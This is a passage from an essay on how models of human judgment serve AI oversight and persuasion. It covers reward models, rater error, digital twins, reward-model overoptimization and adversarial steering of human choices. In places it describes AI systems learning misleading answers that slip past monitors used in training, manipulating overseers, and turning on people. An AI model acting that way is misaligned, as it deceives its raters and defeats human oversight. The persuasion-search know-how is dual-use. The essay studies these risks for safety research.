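| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A campaign with a perfect model of voters and a million advertisements to choose from would have gained 1.5 points in the 2020 presidential race. Even that figure is generous, because it is based on effects on survey respondents who had just watched the advertisement, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field.

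Small gains can still matter. The spread in advertisements' effects is about half the average effect, so a campaign that could perfectly predict the best of 12 advertisements would make its advertising roughly 80% more effective. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign and found that it should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing advertisements. They also found that choosing an above-average advertisement over a below-average one could easily decide a close race.

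The ceiling also applies only to the pool of candidates from which σ came. This mattered in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, where AI systems competed with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in text conversations about British policy. The humans varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points within a group. If persuasive ability is normally distributed with that spread, the most persuasive of eight billion people would beat the average by about 4.5 points, whereas the AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6.

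They apparently managed this by saying more. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while one held to human length and typing speed made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. Measuring only the spread among humans would have badly underestimated what a different kind of persuader could do. Reinforcement learning can also produce persuasion outside the original pool, since it changes the generator itself. But changing the generator doesn't always help. In an experiment described by Bocconi University, which used single political messages from 24 language models of very different sizes, making the models bigger did not by itself make them much more persuasive.

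The argument from small differences is weakest for raters. Choosing the candidate that a model scores highest could decide most ratings, even if the same method could barely move an election, where voters' opinions have withstood years of campaigning. A rater may have no view on whether an answer is correct until reading it, and answers to a hard question can differ enormously. Suppose the answers' Bradley–Terry scores have a standard deviation of one point and the model predicts them perfectly. The best of 12 answers then leads the average answer by 1.6 points, and a rater would prefer it 84% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the figure is 96%.

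### Rivals

If both sides in an election use equally good models and equally varied messages, their gains cancel out. Some evidence suggests that a second message can undo a first. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models raised belief substantially, and later corrections reversed the effect. But the researchers gave those corrections to people who were already taking part, while a fact-checker or rival campaign would first have to get the same people's attention.

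Rivals are also seldom equal. If σ is 0.5 points and both sides predict perfectly, a campaign that chooses from 1,000 messages gains 0.8 points over one that chooses from 12. Hewitt and colleagues argue that testing increases the influence of money in elections, because a better advertisement is worth most to a campaign that can afford to show it widely. A cheap judgment model could replace some of the survey respondents, who cost about $2.50 each in their simulations, but the campaign would still have to pay for airtime. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides rent their AI from the same few companies, those companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for.

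Equally matched rivals leave opinion roughly where it began, which is reassuring only if that opinion was sensible. To move opinion towards the truth, a rival has to expose the flaws in the other side's case. Rushing expects two opposed AIs to help about as much as AI debate does in general, and says it isn't clear how well debate works.

Raters usually don't hear anyone argue against the answer they are judging. Even when they compare two answers side by side, neither includes a critique of the other. The same model often wrote both, so they may share a flaw that raters tend to miss, and choosing between them can't reveal it. Reviewers of a paper also have to think of the objections themselves.

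## The case that oversight needs models of human judgment

Other researchers think overseers need models of human judgment. AI systems produce far more than anyone can read, so something has to judge most of it on people's behalf, and a model that predicts people's mistakes could help them make fewer. On this view, developers should make these models more accurate and use them better instead of trying to keep AI systems from learning about people.

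### More output than people can rate

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train AI on tasks for which nobody could easily write a scoring rule. Reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to score all of it would have been "prohibitively expensive", so they trained a reward model on a small sample of human judgments. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips, usually taking three to five seconds to choose. About an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and people judged less than 1% of what the AI did. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research programme for alignment, partly because users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want.

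The volume of judgments has since grown. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA trained an open model using 128 prompts, with 16 responses to each, at every step of reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reward model to compare every pair of responses to a prompt. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, so comparing every pair for 128 prompts would take 15,360 comparisons per step. Human raters would need 768 hours for a single step if they spent three minutes on each comparison, the time Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators per question.

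Developers collect far fewer human ratings than that. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs of responses, about 50,000 of them from two open datasets of ratings. That many comparisons would last just over three steps. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new ratings and took every reward in this stage of training from a reward model that someone else had published.

Some tasks don't need a model of human judgment, because a computer can check a mathematical answer or test a program by running it. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines automatic checks with scores from language models acting as judges, on tasks ranging from mathematics to general chat. The argument from scarcity applies to tasks that automatic checks can't cover, including most advice and most long documents.

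Even a single document can be hard to review if it is long enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, gives the example of a contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. The report suggests training a second AI to point out flaws, so that a lawyer only has to judge a few lines. For this to work, the second AI has to be good at predicting what a lawyer would accept as a flaw.

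Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the shortage of human checking to limit the whole economy. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of having AI do a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They point out that the first widely adopted AI products, such as chat and images, produced output that people can check in seconds. But they don't think AI checkers solve the problem, because AI systems share blind spots and checking one with another creates false confidence. A reward model shares its raters' blind spots almost by design, since it is trained to reproduce their choices, including their mistakes. Developers therefore need some substitute for scarce human rating, but it doesn't follow that the substitute should predict approval.

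A judgment model could also help people decide which AI work to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, about a quarter less, presumably because the second system was better at picking out the cases that needed human review.

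### Garrabrant and Shah

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied in detail to Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to develop AI without human models. In February 2021 he discussed the proposal with Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) contains the transcript.

Shah argued that an AI will always have some information about people, because it needs to know something about human preferences to do anything people like. He preferred to talk about how much an AI models people, on a scale from 0 to 10, and thought this depended more on the AI's task than on its training method. An AI that does physics can learn rather little about people even if people train it, while one that does marketing will learn a great deal about them however it is trained.

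Oversight adds to this information. Developers can reward an AI for its results alone, or also for how it reached them. Results can be fairly independent of people, as in Shah's example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. But nobody has a complete, human-independent rule for good reasoning, so feedback on reasoning depends on human judgment. An AI that learns to satisfy that feedback learns about the people giving it. Shah guessed that such feedback would increase a physics system's information about people roughly tenfold, a number he said he had made up, and a marketing system's by perhaps 1%.

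This was partly a concession, since Shah had first made the stronger claim that the source of the feedback made little difference, then changed his mind during the conversation. But the same point supports his case for human models. If developers keep an AI ignorant of people, they can't train its reasoning with human feedback, and the AI may reach good results by a process nobody would endorse. Shah thought human oversight of an AI's reasoning could plausibly make the AI much safer, so he saw losing that oversight as the main drawback of avoiding human models.

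Developers could still inspect such an AI's reasoning, provided that what they found didn't feed back into training. Garrabrant's answer depends on this kind of inspection. He said his main reason had changed since the original essay, and that he now worried mostly about what overseers could detect. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it meant to help people or manipulate them. So he wanted a rule that overseers might be able to check, which meant forbidding all thinking about people, even if it was harmless.

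Garrabrant also described two risks, and wasn't sure which was greater. An AI that learns to reason without human guidance has to find its methods through something like evolution, and they may be alien and hard to understand. If it learns from human guidance instead, it may reason in more familiar ways, but overseers can't check it for thoughts about people, because it is supposed to have them. He wanted researchers to study both approaches, and thought they had badly neglected learning without human guidance.

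Shah mostly accepted that an AI ignorant of people would be safer if it was only somewhat smarter than humans, but he was much more afraid of it at higher levels of ability. If such an AI had goals, it might want more resources, study the outside world to get them, quickly learn about people and then turn on them, whereas an AI trained with human oversight might by then have acquired the aim of helping. Garrabrant replied that he wanted to rely on the ignorant AI only until it had produced technology that made a safer approach possible.

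Both thought the plan was unlikely to work, but they disagreed about the alternatives. Shah thought an approach using human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed, while Garrabrant knew of no plan he considered likely to work. Most of this disagreement came from how much each trusted oversight. Shah expected it to be good enough that an AI could learn about people without manipulating them. They agreed on a modest policy of preferring tasks like physics and engineering to tasks like sales, though Shah considered this largely separate from technical research.

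Neither Shah nor Garrabrant had evidence on the main question, whether overseers can tell helpful reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. In practice, developers have taken Shah's side. The leading systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they can no longer be kept ignorant of people, and Garrabrant's clear line still applies mainly to specialized scientific systems. His doubts about oversight are now more pressing because the leading systems already have the knowledge he wanted to exclude.

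### Correcting for human error

Defenders of judgment models can argue that these models are the best way to predict when people will be wrong, since people often can't tell for themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced silent defects, which are faults in code with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. The researchers recorded gaze and physiological signals along with behaviour, hoping to learn when to call a person's attention back to the work.

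Giving people more help may not be enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simple aids for evaluators who knew that an AI was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage. In one study, showing arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Since there was no overall gain, it cannot have helped as much when the AI was right. The aid might work better if a judgment model predicted when evaluators were about to defer to a wrong answer, and they saw both arguments only then.

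How much expert time a model of human judgment could save depends on how well it predicts raters' mistakes. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and hurried raters approve 40 of the wrong ones. Experts have time to check 100 answers. If they choose at random, they will find four of the 40 on average. If they check the 100 answers that the model predicts are most likely to mislead raters, and half of the 40 are among them, they will find 20.

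Developers could also reinterpret the ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. Asking more raters wouldn't have helped if they all watched the same misleading video. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the raters believed had happened. If they believed the hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that they want the ball grasped, and training can reward grasping.

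In their formal version, a behaviour has features, such as grasping and hovering, and a person gives each feature a value. The person's rating adds up these values according to how strongly the person believes each feature is present:

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature).

The correct score uses the actual strengths instead. If developers know what raters believed, they can work out the raters' values from the ratings and apply them to what really happened. But if raters mistake every hovering hand for a grasping one, developers can't learn from the ratings how they value hovering. The raters need to see hovering that they recognize as hovering, perhaps from another camera angle. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the raters' beliefs, taken over everything they see, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. The work is purely theoretical,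 and they admit that nobody can model human beliefs exactly or even list the features people use. They suggest using large AI models to approximate both.

The DeepMind report also suggests correcting for bias by "inverting" a model of human behaviour, or more ambitiously by learning the biases from data. It gives the example of raters who prefer longer answers. Developers could subtract the approval that came from length alone if it were a fixed amount, but longer answers are often more informative, so subtracting the whole effect would penalize useful detail. An earlier attempt to learn people's biases and goals together, which Shah discussed in an interview with Filan (2020), runs into the same difficulty, because someone who makes an odd choice may be mistaken or may want something odd.

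Simulated respondents can protect people by taking their place in risky tests. *Social Simulacra* (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to fill planned online communities with simulated members, including trolls, so that designers could see whether their rules could handle bad behaviour. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) recommends simulation for research on disinformation and harassment, which could harm real participants. An AI company could have a new chatbot talk to thousands of simulated voters and look for conversations that leave the voters with false beliefs. The test would miss harms to people whom the simulation gets wrong, and *Recalibrating the Compass* warns that language models still show significant stereotype biases.

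A judgment model can also help fit explanations to their readers. If it predicts that a doctor will follow an AI's advice too readily in a certain kind of case, the system can choose an explanation that encourages more caution. This is most useful when the available information shows only that the doctor is more likely than the AI to be right, since the system could withhold advice that was known to be wrong.

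### The same model in other hands

All these uses require predicting people's mistakes, and anyone who wanted to exploit those mistakes would need the same predictions. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that the same models of behaviour could improve people's decisions in most tasks or make their decisions less fair, depending on who adjusted the explanations. People generally noticed nothing wrong. Even the helpful use is uncomfortable by Jones and Bergen's test, because people steered to the right decision by an altered explanation might still feel used when they find out.

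A defender also needs more information than a persuader. A persuader only needs to predict H, the judgment a person will give. To find misleading messages, a defender has to predict the human error, H − Q, and so needs an independent estimate of quality, Q. For raters, slow expert checks on a sample of answers can provide that estimate. For voters, there is no agreed measure of Q, so a defender may not know which changes of opinion to prevent, while a campaign can use a more accurate model of voters immediately.

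Restricting access to judgment models would help only in some cases. Anyone can download the reward model used in Rufus-Air and privately search for outputs it scores highly, and others can build their own models from public datasets of human ratings. A company can still protect a model trained on private records of its users. Where persuaders can build a model, defenders gain nothing by going without one, which is probably the best practical argument for Shah's position.

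But developers usually use a reward model most in their own training process, which restrictions on outsiders don't affect. A model that flags misleading answers protects people as long as the AI isn't optimizing against it. If developers penalize every flagged answer during training, the AI may learn to write misleading answers that the model misses, and the experts in the earlier example would no longer find 20 of the 40. The DeepMind report gives a similar warning about monitors, the systems that check an AI for bad behaviour, and says developers may want to avoid using them as a training signal.

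Keeping a judgment model out of training doesn't entirely solve this problem. If a company releases whichever version of a chatbot draws the fewest complaints from simulated respondents, it is still selecting for versions that get past the test, as Kumar and Garrabrant's engineers do when they reject flawed designs.

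## How accurately models predict human judgment

A judgment model has to predict people well to be useful for either exploiting overseers or helping them. Accuracy figures are hard to interpret on their own. Predicting 84% of people's choices is impressive if a simple guess gets 50% right, but much less so if the guess gets 77%. Accuracy also has a ceiling because people are inconsistent, and no model can predict the part of an answer that would change if the person were asked again a week later.

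Researchers often estimate the ceiling on a model's accuracy by asking people the same questions twice, but this can underestimate it. Suppose people give their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Their answers on two occasions will agree only 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with themselves may therefore still have room to improve.

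### Choices in psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, an attempt at a general model of human choice. Binz and colleagues built it by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They tested it on the choices of people who weren't in the training data, scoring it by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice. Lower scores are better, and a coin flip between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialized cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, and the cognitive models gave it 57%.

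Centaur's accuracy on familiar experiments may be close to the best possible. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. The eight they compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and their copy of Centaur scored in the same range. (They averaged by experiment, so these scores aren't comparable with Centaur's 0.44.) Because a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted people about as well as one with 70 billion, much of the remaining error is probably noise in people's choices, although Oh and Gobet can't rule out a limit in the training method. On eighteen new experiments, the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033. Only three of all fourteen beat the best model that had no training on human choices, so most had learned little that carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

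Oh and Gobet tested whether their models used the content of the experiments or only extrapolated from each person's earlier choices, as some critics suspected Centaur did. They hid the content of the stimuli and feedback but left the earlier choices visible. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so they must have been using the content.

In a more damaging criticism of Centaur, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice, given all the earlier ones, from producing a whole series of choices. A gambler might play the left-hand machine 50 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and play the right-hand one from then on. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be wrong only once, but if it played alone, it would play the left-hand machine forever. In a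 task like this, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but it adapted less well when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched.

Binz and colleagues reported more human-like results when Centaur played alone. In one gambling task it scored 54.1 on average, against 52.8 for people. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, didn't change its play when it had more turns left, so similar average scores can come from different behaviour.

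How much this matters to a persuader depends on how they search. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model predicted the effect of one reply at a time, given the real person's earlier messages, which is closer to the kind of prediction Centaur does well. A persuader who searches by rehearsing whole conversations with a simulated respondent needs the kind of prediction Centaur does badly.

Other objections matter less for persuasion. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. That is a serious fault in a psychological theory, but a persuader only needs the predictions. These can be useful slightly outside the training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found theories in Centaur's simulated choices that also held for people, on a task closely related to ones in Centaur's training. It recommends using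 human participants as tasks get further from that training.

### Results of experiments

Choosing a persuasive message requires predicting how much it will change people's answers, which is harder than predicting the answers themselves. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans under each experimental condition, then compared the answers across conditions. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used a slightly different set of effects and found that the predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. Even perfect predictions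 would score somewhat below 1, because each experiment measures its effect with sampling noise.

An older and narrower test supports the same conclusion. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared forecasts for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions with its actual results. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts, and only 0.07 for the earlier GPT-3.5.

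Models predict effects less accurately when those effects depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, meaning cases where one factor changes the effect of another. GPT-4 also distorted the sizes of effects. Someone can choose one message for everybody using only main effects, but tailoring messages requires knowing the interactions, such as whether an argument about costs works better on older voters.

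A newer language model or a better assistant does not necessarily predict human judgment more accurately. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Post-training made models behave less like people in every model family tested. The loss was larger in newer models, even though the raw models kept improving. More rational behaviour tended to replace the human-like biases that earlier models had shown.

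Developers can recover some of the loss by training on human data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, their model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than the original model's. But a simulation can produce realistic answers and still mispredict how a treatment, such as a message, changes them. Li and Ji (2026) therefore argue, in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, that researchers should judge simulations by the effects they predict.

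### Copies of individuals

Digital twins, the simulated respondents that stand for particular people, look accurate by the usual measure. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a test in which language models answered survey questions for people who had given interviews and completed other surveys. The twins matched people's answers 86% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Twins given only demographic details, such as age and sex, reached 74%, so the rest of the data on each person closed a little under half of the gap to 100%. Twins based on interviews reached 80% on a personality test and 66% on economic games, in which people make choices about money. A persuader would care more about predicting such choices than about predicting personality scores.

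A larger dataset, Twin-2K-500, has more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its basic twins were 71.7% accurate, which was 87.7% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. That rate was therefore about 82%, as in the yes-or-no example above. If all the questions had been of that type and people had been equally consistent on each, a perfect model would have scored 90%, and the twins' accuracy would have been only about 80% of that score. The twins also reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for.

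A model can match most of a person's answers without capturing what distinguishes that person, since most people give the common answer to most questions. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study that found digital twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they copy, and *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that more detailed personas don't solve the problem. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A campaign that tested messages on simulated respondents could therefore overestimate how well tailoring messages to each group works.

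### Persuasion

For *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) collected 87,204 decisions from 245 people playing a mobile game. In each round, a computerized travel agent chose one of seven real reviews of a hotel and showed the player its text. The agent earned a point whenever the player went to the hotel, but the player earned one only for going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. Some agents always sent the most flattering review, and others were honest or adapted to the player's last decision.

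The researchers trained models on 210 players and tested them on 35 others, who faced agents with different strategies. The best models predicted about 84% of decisions correctly. A baseline that predicted whatever most earlier players had done after the same review got 77.4%, so modelling the players and the history of the game added only six or seven percentage points. The researchers didn't measure the highest accuracy a model could reach, which would have required putting the same player in the same situation twice.

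Most decisions were easy to predict, so average accuracy doesn't show how badly the models did on the rest. When the researchers trained 15 copies of one model from different random starts, the copies disagreed on 15% of the decisions. Accuracy on these decisions was 53.7%, slightly below the simple baseline's 56.1%. Adding artificial players to the training data raised it to 60.8%. These uncertain cases probably matter most to a persuader, who gains little from knowing about players whose minds are already made up.

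Language models can supply some of the training data. In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on games played by about 4,000 artificial players. It predicted 79.1% of real people's choices, more than the same model did when trained on 110 real players. Training on players who reacted only to the tone of each review gave 76.6%. However, the model trained on artificial players was less well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities were less trustworthy. That is a drawback for a search, which picks whatever has the highest predicted probability of success.

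*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a system called PersuasionTrace to study open-ended conversation. GPT-5 tried to change participants' minds about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and the participants reported their belief after each message. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest changed it a lot early on and then partly returned to their original view.

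One simulated respondent uses a belief network, a small set of related beliefs with links showing how each affects the others. A language model first breaks the persuader's message into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each one supports. The network then updates, and a language model writes a reply to match the new beliefs. On a 100-point scale of human-likeness, conversations with this respondent scored 81.3, compared with 64.7 for a plainly prompted language model and 80.0 for real people, the nominal ceiling.

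The scores came from another language model, so they show only that a model rated the network's conversations as humanlike. In a separate test with 76 people and one claim, the researchers checked how well each simulator predicted people's beliefs after a conversation. The average errors were nearly the same, at 14.3 points out of 100 for the belief network and 14.5 for the plain language model. Predicting each person's beliefs from those of another participant with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 15.1 points. Both simulators did better than that, but the comparison is lenient because any single person's answers are noisy. The simulators of Old Bailey courts described earlier have an even weaker link to people. Cheng and colleagues reduced belief errors by 26.5% with training, but they measured those errors against the equations the models were supposed to follow.

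Models predict a person's judgment somewhat better when they know more about the person. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this with real arguments from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people mark the replies that changed their minds. The researchers removed the person's last message, had a language model write it instead, and had a second model score how persuaded the writer seemed. They then calculated the AUC, the chance that a successful conversation gets a higher score than an unsuccessful one. Guessing would give 50%. The AUC was 60.5% without personal information and 66.9% with a profile built from the person's activity and writing style on Reddit. When the scoring model read the person's real last message, the AUC was 96%, so the profile closed less than a fifth of the gap between predicted and real messages.

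If successes and failures were equally common and the scores were normally distributed, an AUC of 66.9% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.3 between score and outcome. That is the lower of the two accuracies in the earlier table of gains from selection. The researchers also compared simulated people with real ones directly, but with only five participants, and the persuasion scores from the two sets of conversations correlated at 0.45.

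### Resistance

Several of these simulators are language models trained to be helpful, and helpful assistants don't walk away from conversations. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) tested whether simulated customers walk away, using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. Chen gave a language model the customer's profile and the conversation up to some point, and asked it to write the customer's next message. A second model then rated the simulated message and the customer's actual next message on a five-point scale, from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

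Simulated messages were on average 0.09 steps too close to buying for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 steps too close for those who didn't. Non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but 13.5% of their simulated ones, and weighed up the purchase in 21.9% of real messages but 40.1% of simulated ones. In Chen's summary, real non-buyers say "not now" and stop, while simulated ones ask about the price. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones, so testing on simulated customers would make pitching look more effective than it is.

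Telling the simulator that it was allowed to be bored, impatient or silent reduced its average error by four fifths. But the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the simulator became more reluctant when playing either group, and was then too reluctant when playing people who went on to buy.

Simulators can also object too much, or to the wrong things. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which an AI assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's next message with one from a simulator given the same conversation. The table shows the share of replies that disputed what the assistant said or insisted on the user's position.

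| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator in the study, objected equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with the user. After a challenge, it often restated or reinterpreted the user's request instead of objecting. Counting about half of those replies as objections would narrow the gap with real users but not close it. Sonnet and Opus objected far too often but responded to challenges about as strongly as people do. Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations, so the results for them are less certain.

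Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant's position was correct. After an endorsement, Luna objected 16% of the time when a judge model rated the position correct and 58% when the judge rated it incorrect. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time, respectively. Luna sometimes corrected a claim that the user it was playing had just made.

This kind of model error could make a search safer. Luna's prediction M is closer to the quality Q than the human judgment H is, because Luna detects falsehoods that people miss. A search against Luna would therefore discard some false messages that would have persuaded real people. Correcting the simulator to match human judgment would remove that protection. But Huang studied ordinary conversations, not messages chosen to fool the simulator. Two judge models also agreed only moderately on which positions were correct.

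### Why averages mislead under search

All these figures are averages over cases that researchers collected without trying to mislead the model. When the model is used to search for a persuasive output, the candidates are more alike than those cases, and the search tends to pick the ones the model overrates.

The correlation of 0.85 for experiments came from comparing effects across 70 studies on many subjects, whereas a persuader usually compares messages on one subject. If the model's errors stay the same size but the messages' true effects vary only a fifth as much as those in the studies, the correlation falls to 0.31, and the gain from best-of-n selection, measured in standard deviations, falls by almost two thirds. The real drop may be smaller, because an error that affects every message on a subject equally doesn't change which one ranks first. The Ψ-Bench figures have the same limitation,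 since they compare conversations about different topics with different people.

Moore and colleagues show how a search could go wrong. They tested a "naive" persuader that only repeated, at every turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. Repetition changed the plainly prompted simulator's belief by 7.6 points more, on average, than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the simulator by less than a point, while repetition moved it from 3% to 92%. The naive persuader ranked second of six by how far it moved the plain simulator, ahead of four leading language models, but last by how far it moved the belief network. Yet the two simulators had been almost equally accurate at predicting where real people's beliefs ended up. An accuracy test run on reasonable arguments would have missed the plain simulator's susceptibility to repetition, but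 a search that included repetition among its candidates could have found it immediately.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how such errors grow in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the classic study of the problem. Like Aouad and colleagues, they searched against small reward models and took a large one's scores as the true reward. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the search's output and the generator's original output. The true reward gained, R, closely followed one curve for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

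best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α is a constant that sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it is pulled down as the search exploits errors. Both differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, and searching further makes the results worse. The predicted reward keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d for best-of-n selection with normally distributed scores.

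In best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 12 candidates has d = 1.25 and a true gain of 0.94, and the best of 1,000 has d = 2.43 and a true gain of 1.25. The true gain rises by a third while the predicted gain roughly doubles. The true gain peaks at about 1,400 candidates. Larger reward models and more training data narrow the gap between predicted and true gain, but someone who sees only the predicted reward can't tell where the peak is.

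Later work has supported the general shape of Gao's curves and shown its limits. In Yu and colleagues' test on mathematics problems, accuracy was already well past its peak at a d of 2.3. Aouad and colleagues' limit on the improvement from extra data suggests that collecting more ratings postpones the peak only slowly. But Gao's formulas are smooth curves fitted to experiments, so they can't predict a sudden collapse like the one in the earlier three-output example.

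How much this weakens persuasion depends on how hard the persuader searches. Hackenburg and colleagues chose among 12 replies at each turn, which corresponds to a d of only 1.25. On Gao's curve, that is past the peak only if β is more than 0.4 times α, so even a mediocre model would probably help. Reinforcement learning against a simulated respondent can move the generator much further from where it started, which makes a trick like bare repetition more likely to score highest.

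## Whether messages chosen with a model move real people

Accurate predictions help a persuader only if messages chosen with them also work on people. To test this fully, researchers fit a model to some people's judgments, search for inputs that push the model towards a chosen result, and then try those inputs on other people. The last step measures transfer, which is how well inputs that work on a judgment model also work on real people. Researchers have run full tests with simple games, decisions based on AI advice and political conversations.

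### Steering players in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used three short online games. For each, they trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict a person's next move from the game so far. They then froze this network and used it as a simulated player to train a second AI, the adversary. The adversary controlled what the simulated player saw or won, and it earned points when the player behaved as the researchers wanted. Training the adversary took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with human players. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

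In the first game, a player chose repeatedly between two squares and learned after each choice whether it had won a cent. The adversary's aim was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Rewarding only the target would have made this trivial, so the researchers required the adversary to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. Once a square had received 25, the software blocked any more. If a square still needed as many rewards as there were turns left, the software assigned it one on every remaining turn.

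The adversary set the rewards for both squares before each choice, but the player saw only the result for the chosen square. A reward on the other square still counted towards that square's 25, even though the player didn't collect it. The adversary could therefore get around the budget by placing the non-target rewards on turns when the player was about to choose the target. To do that, it had to predict the player's choices.

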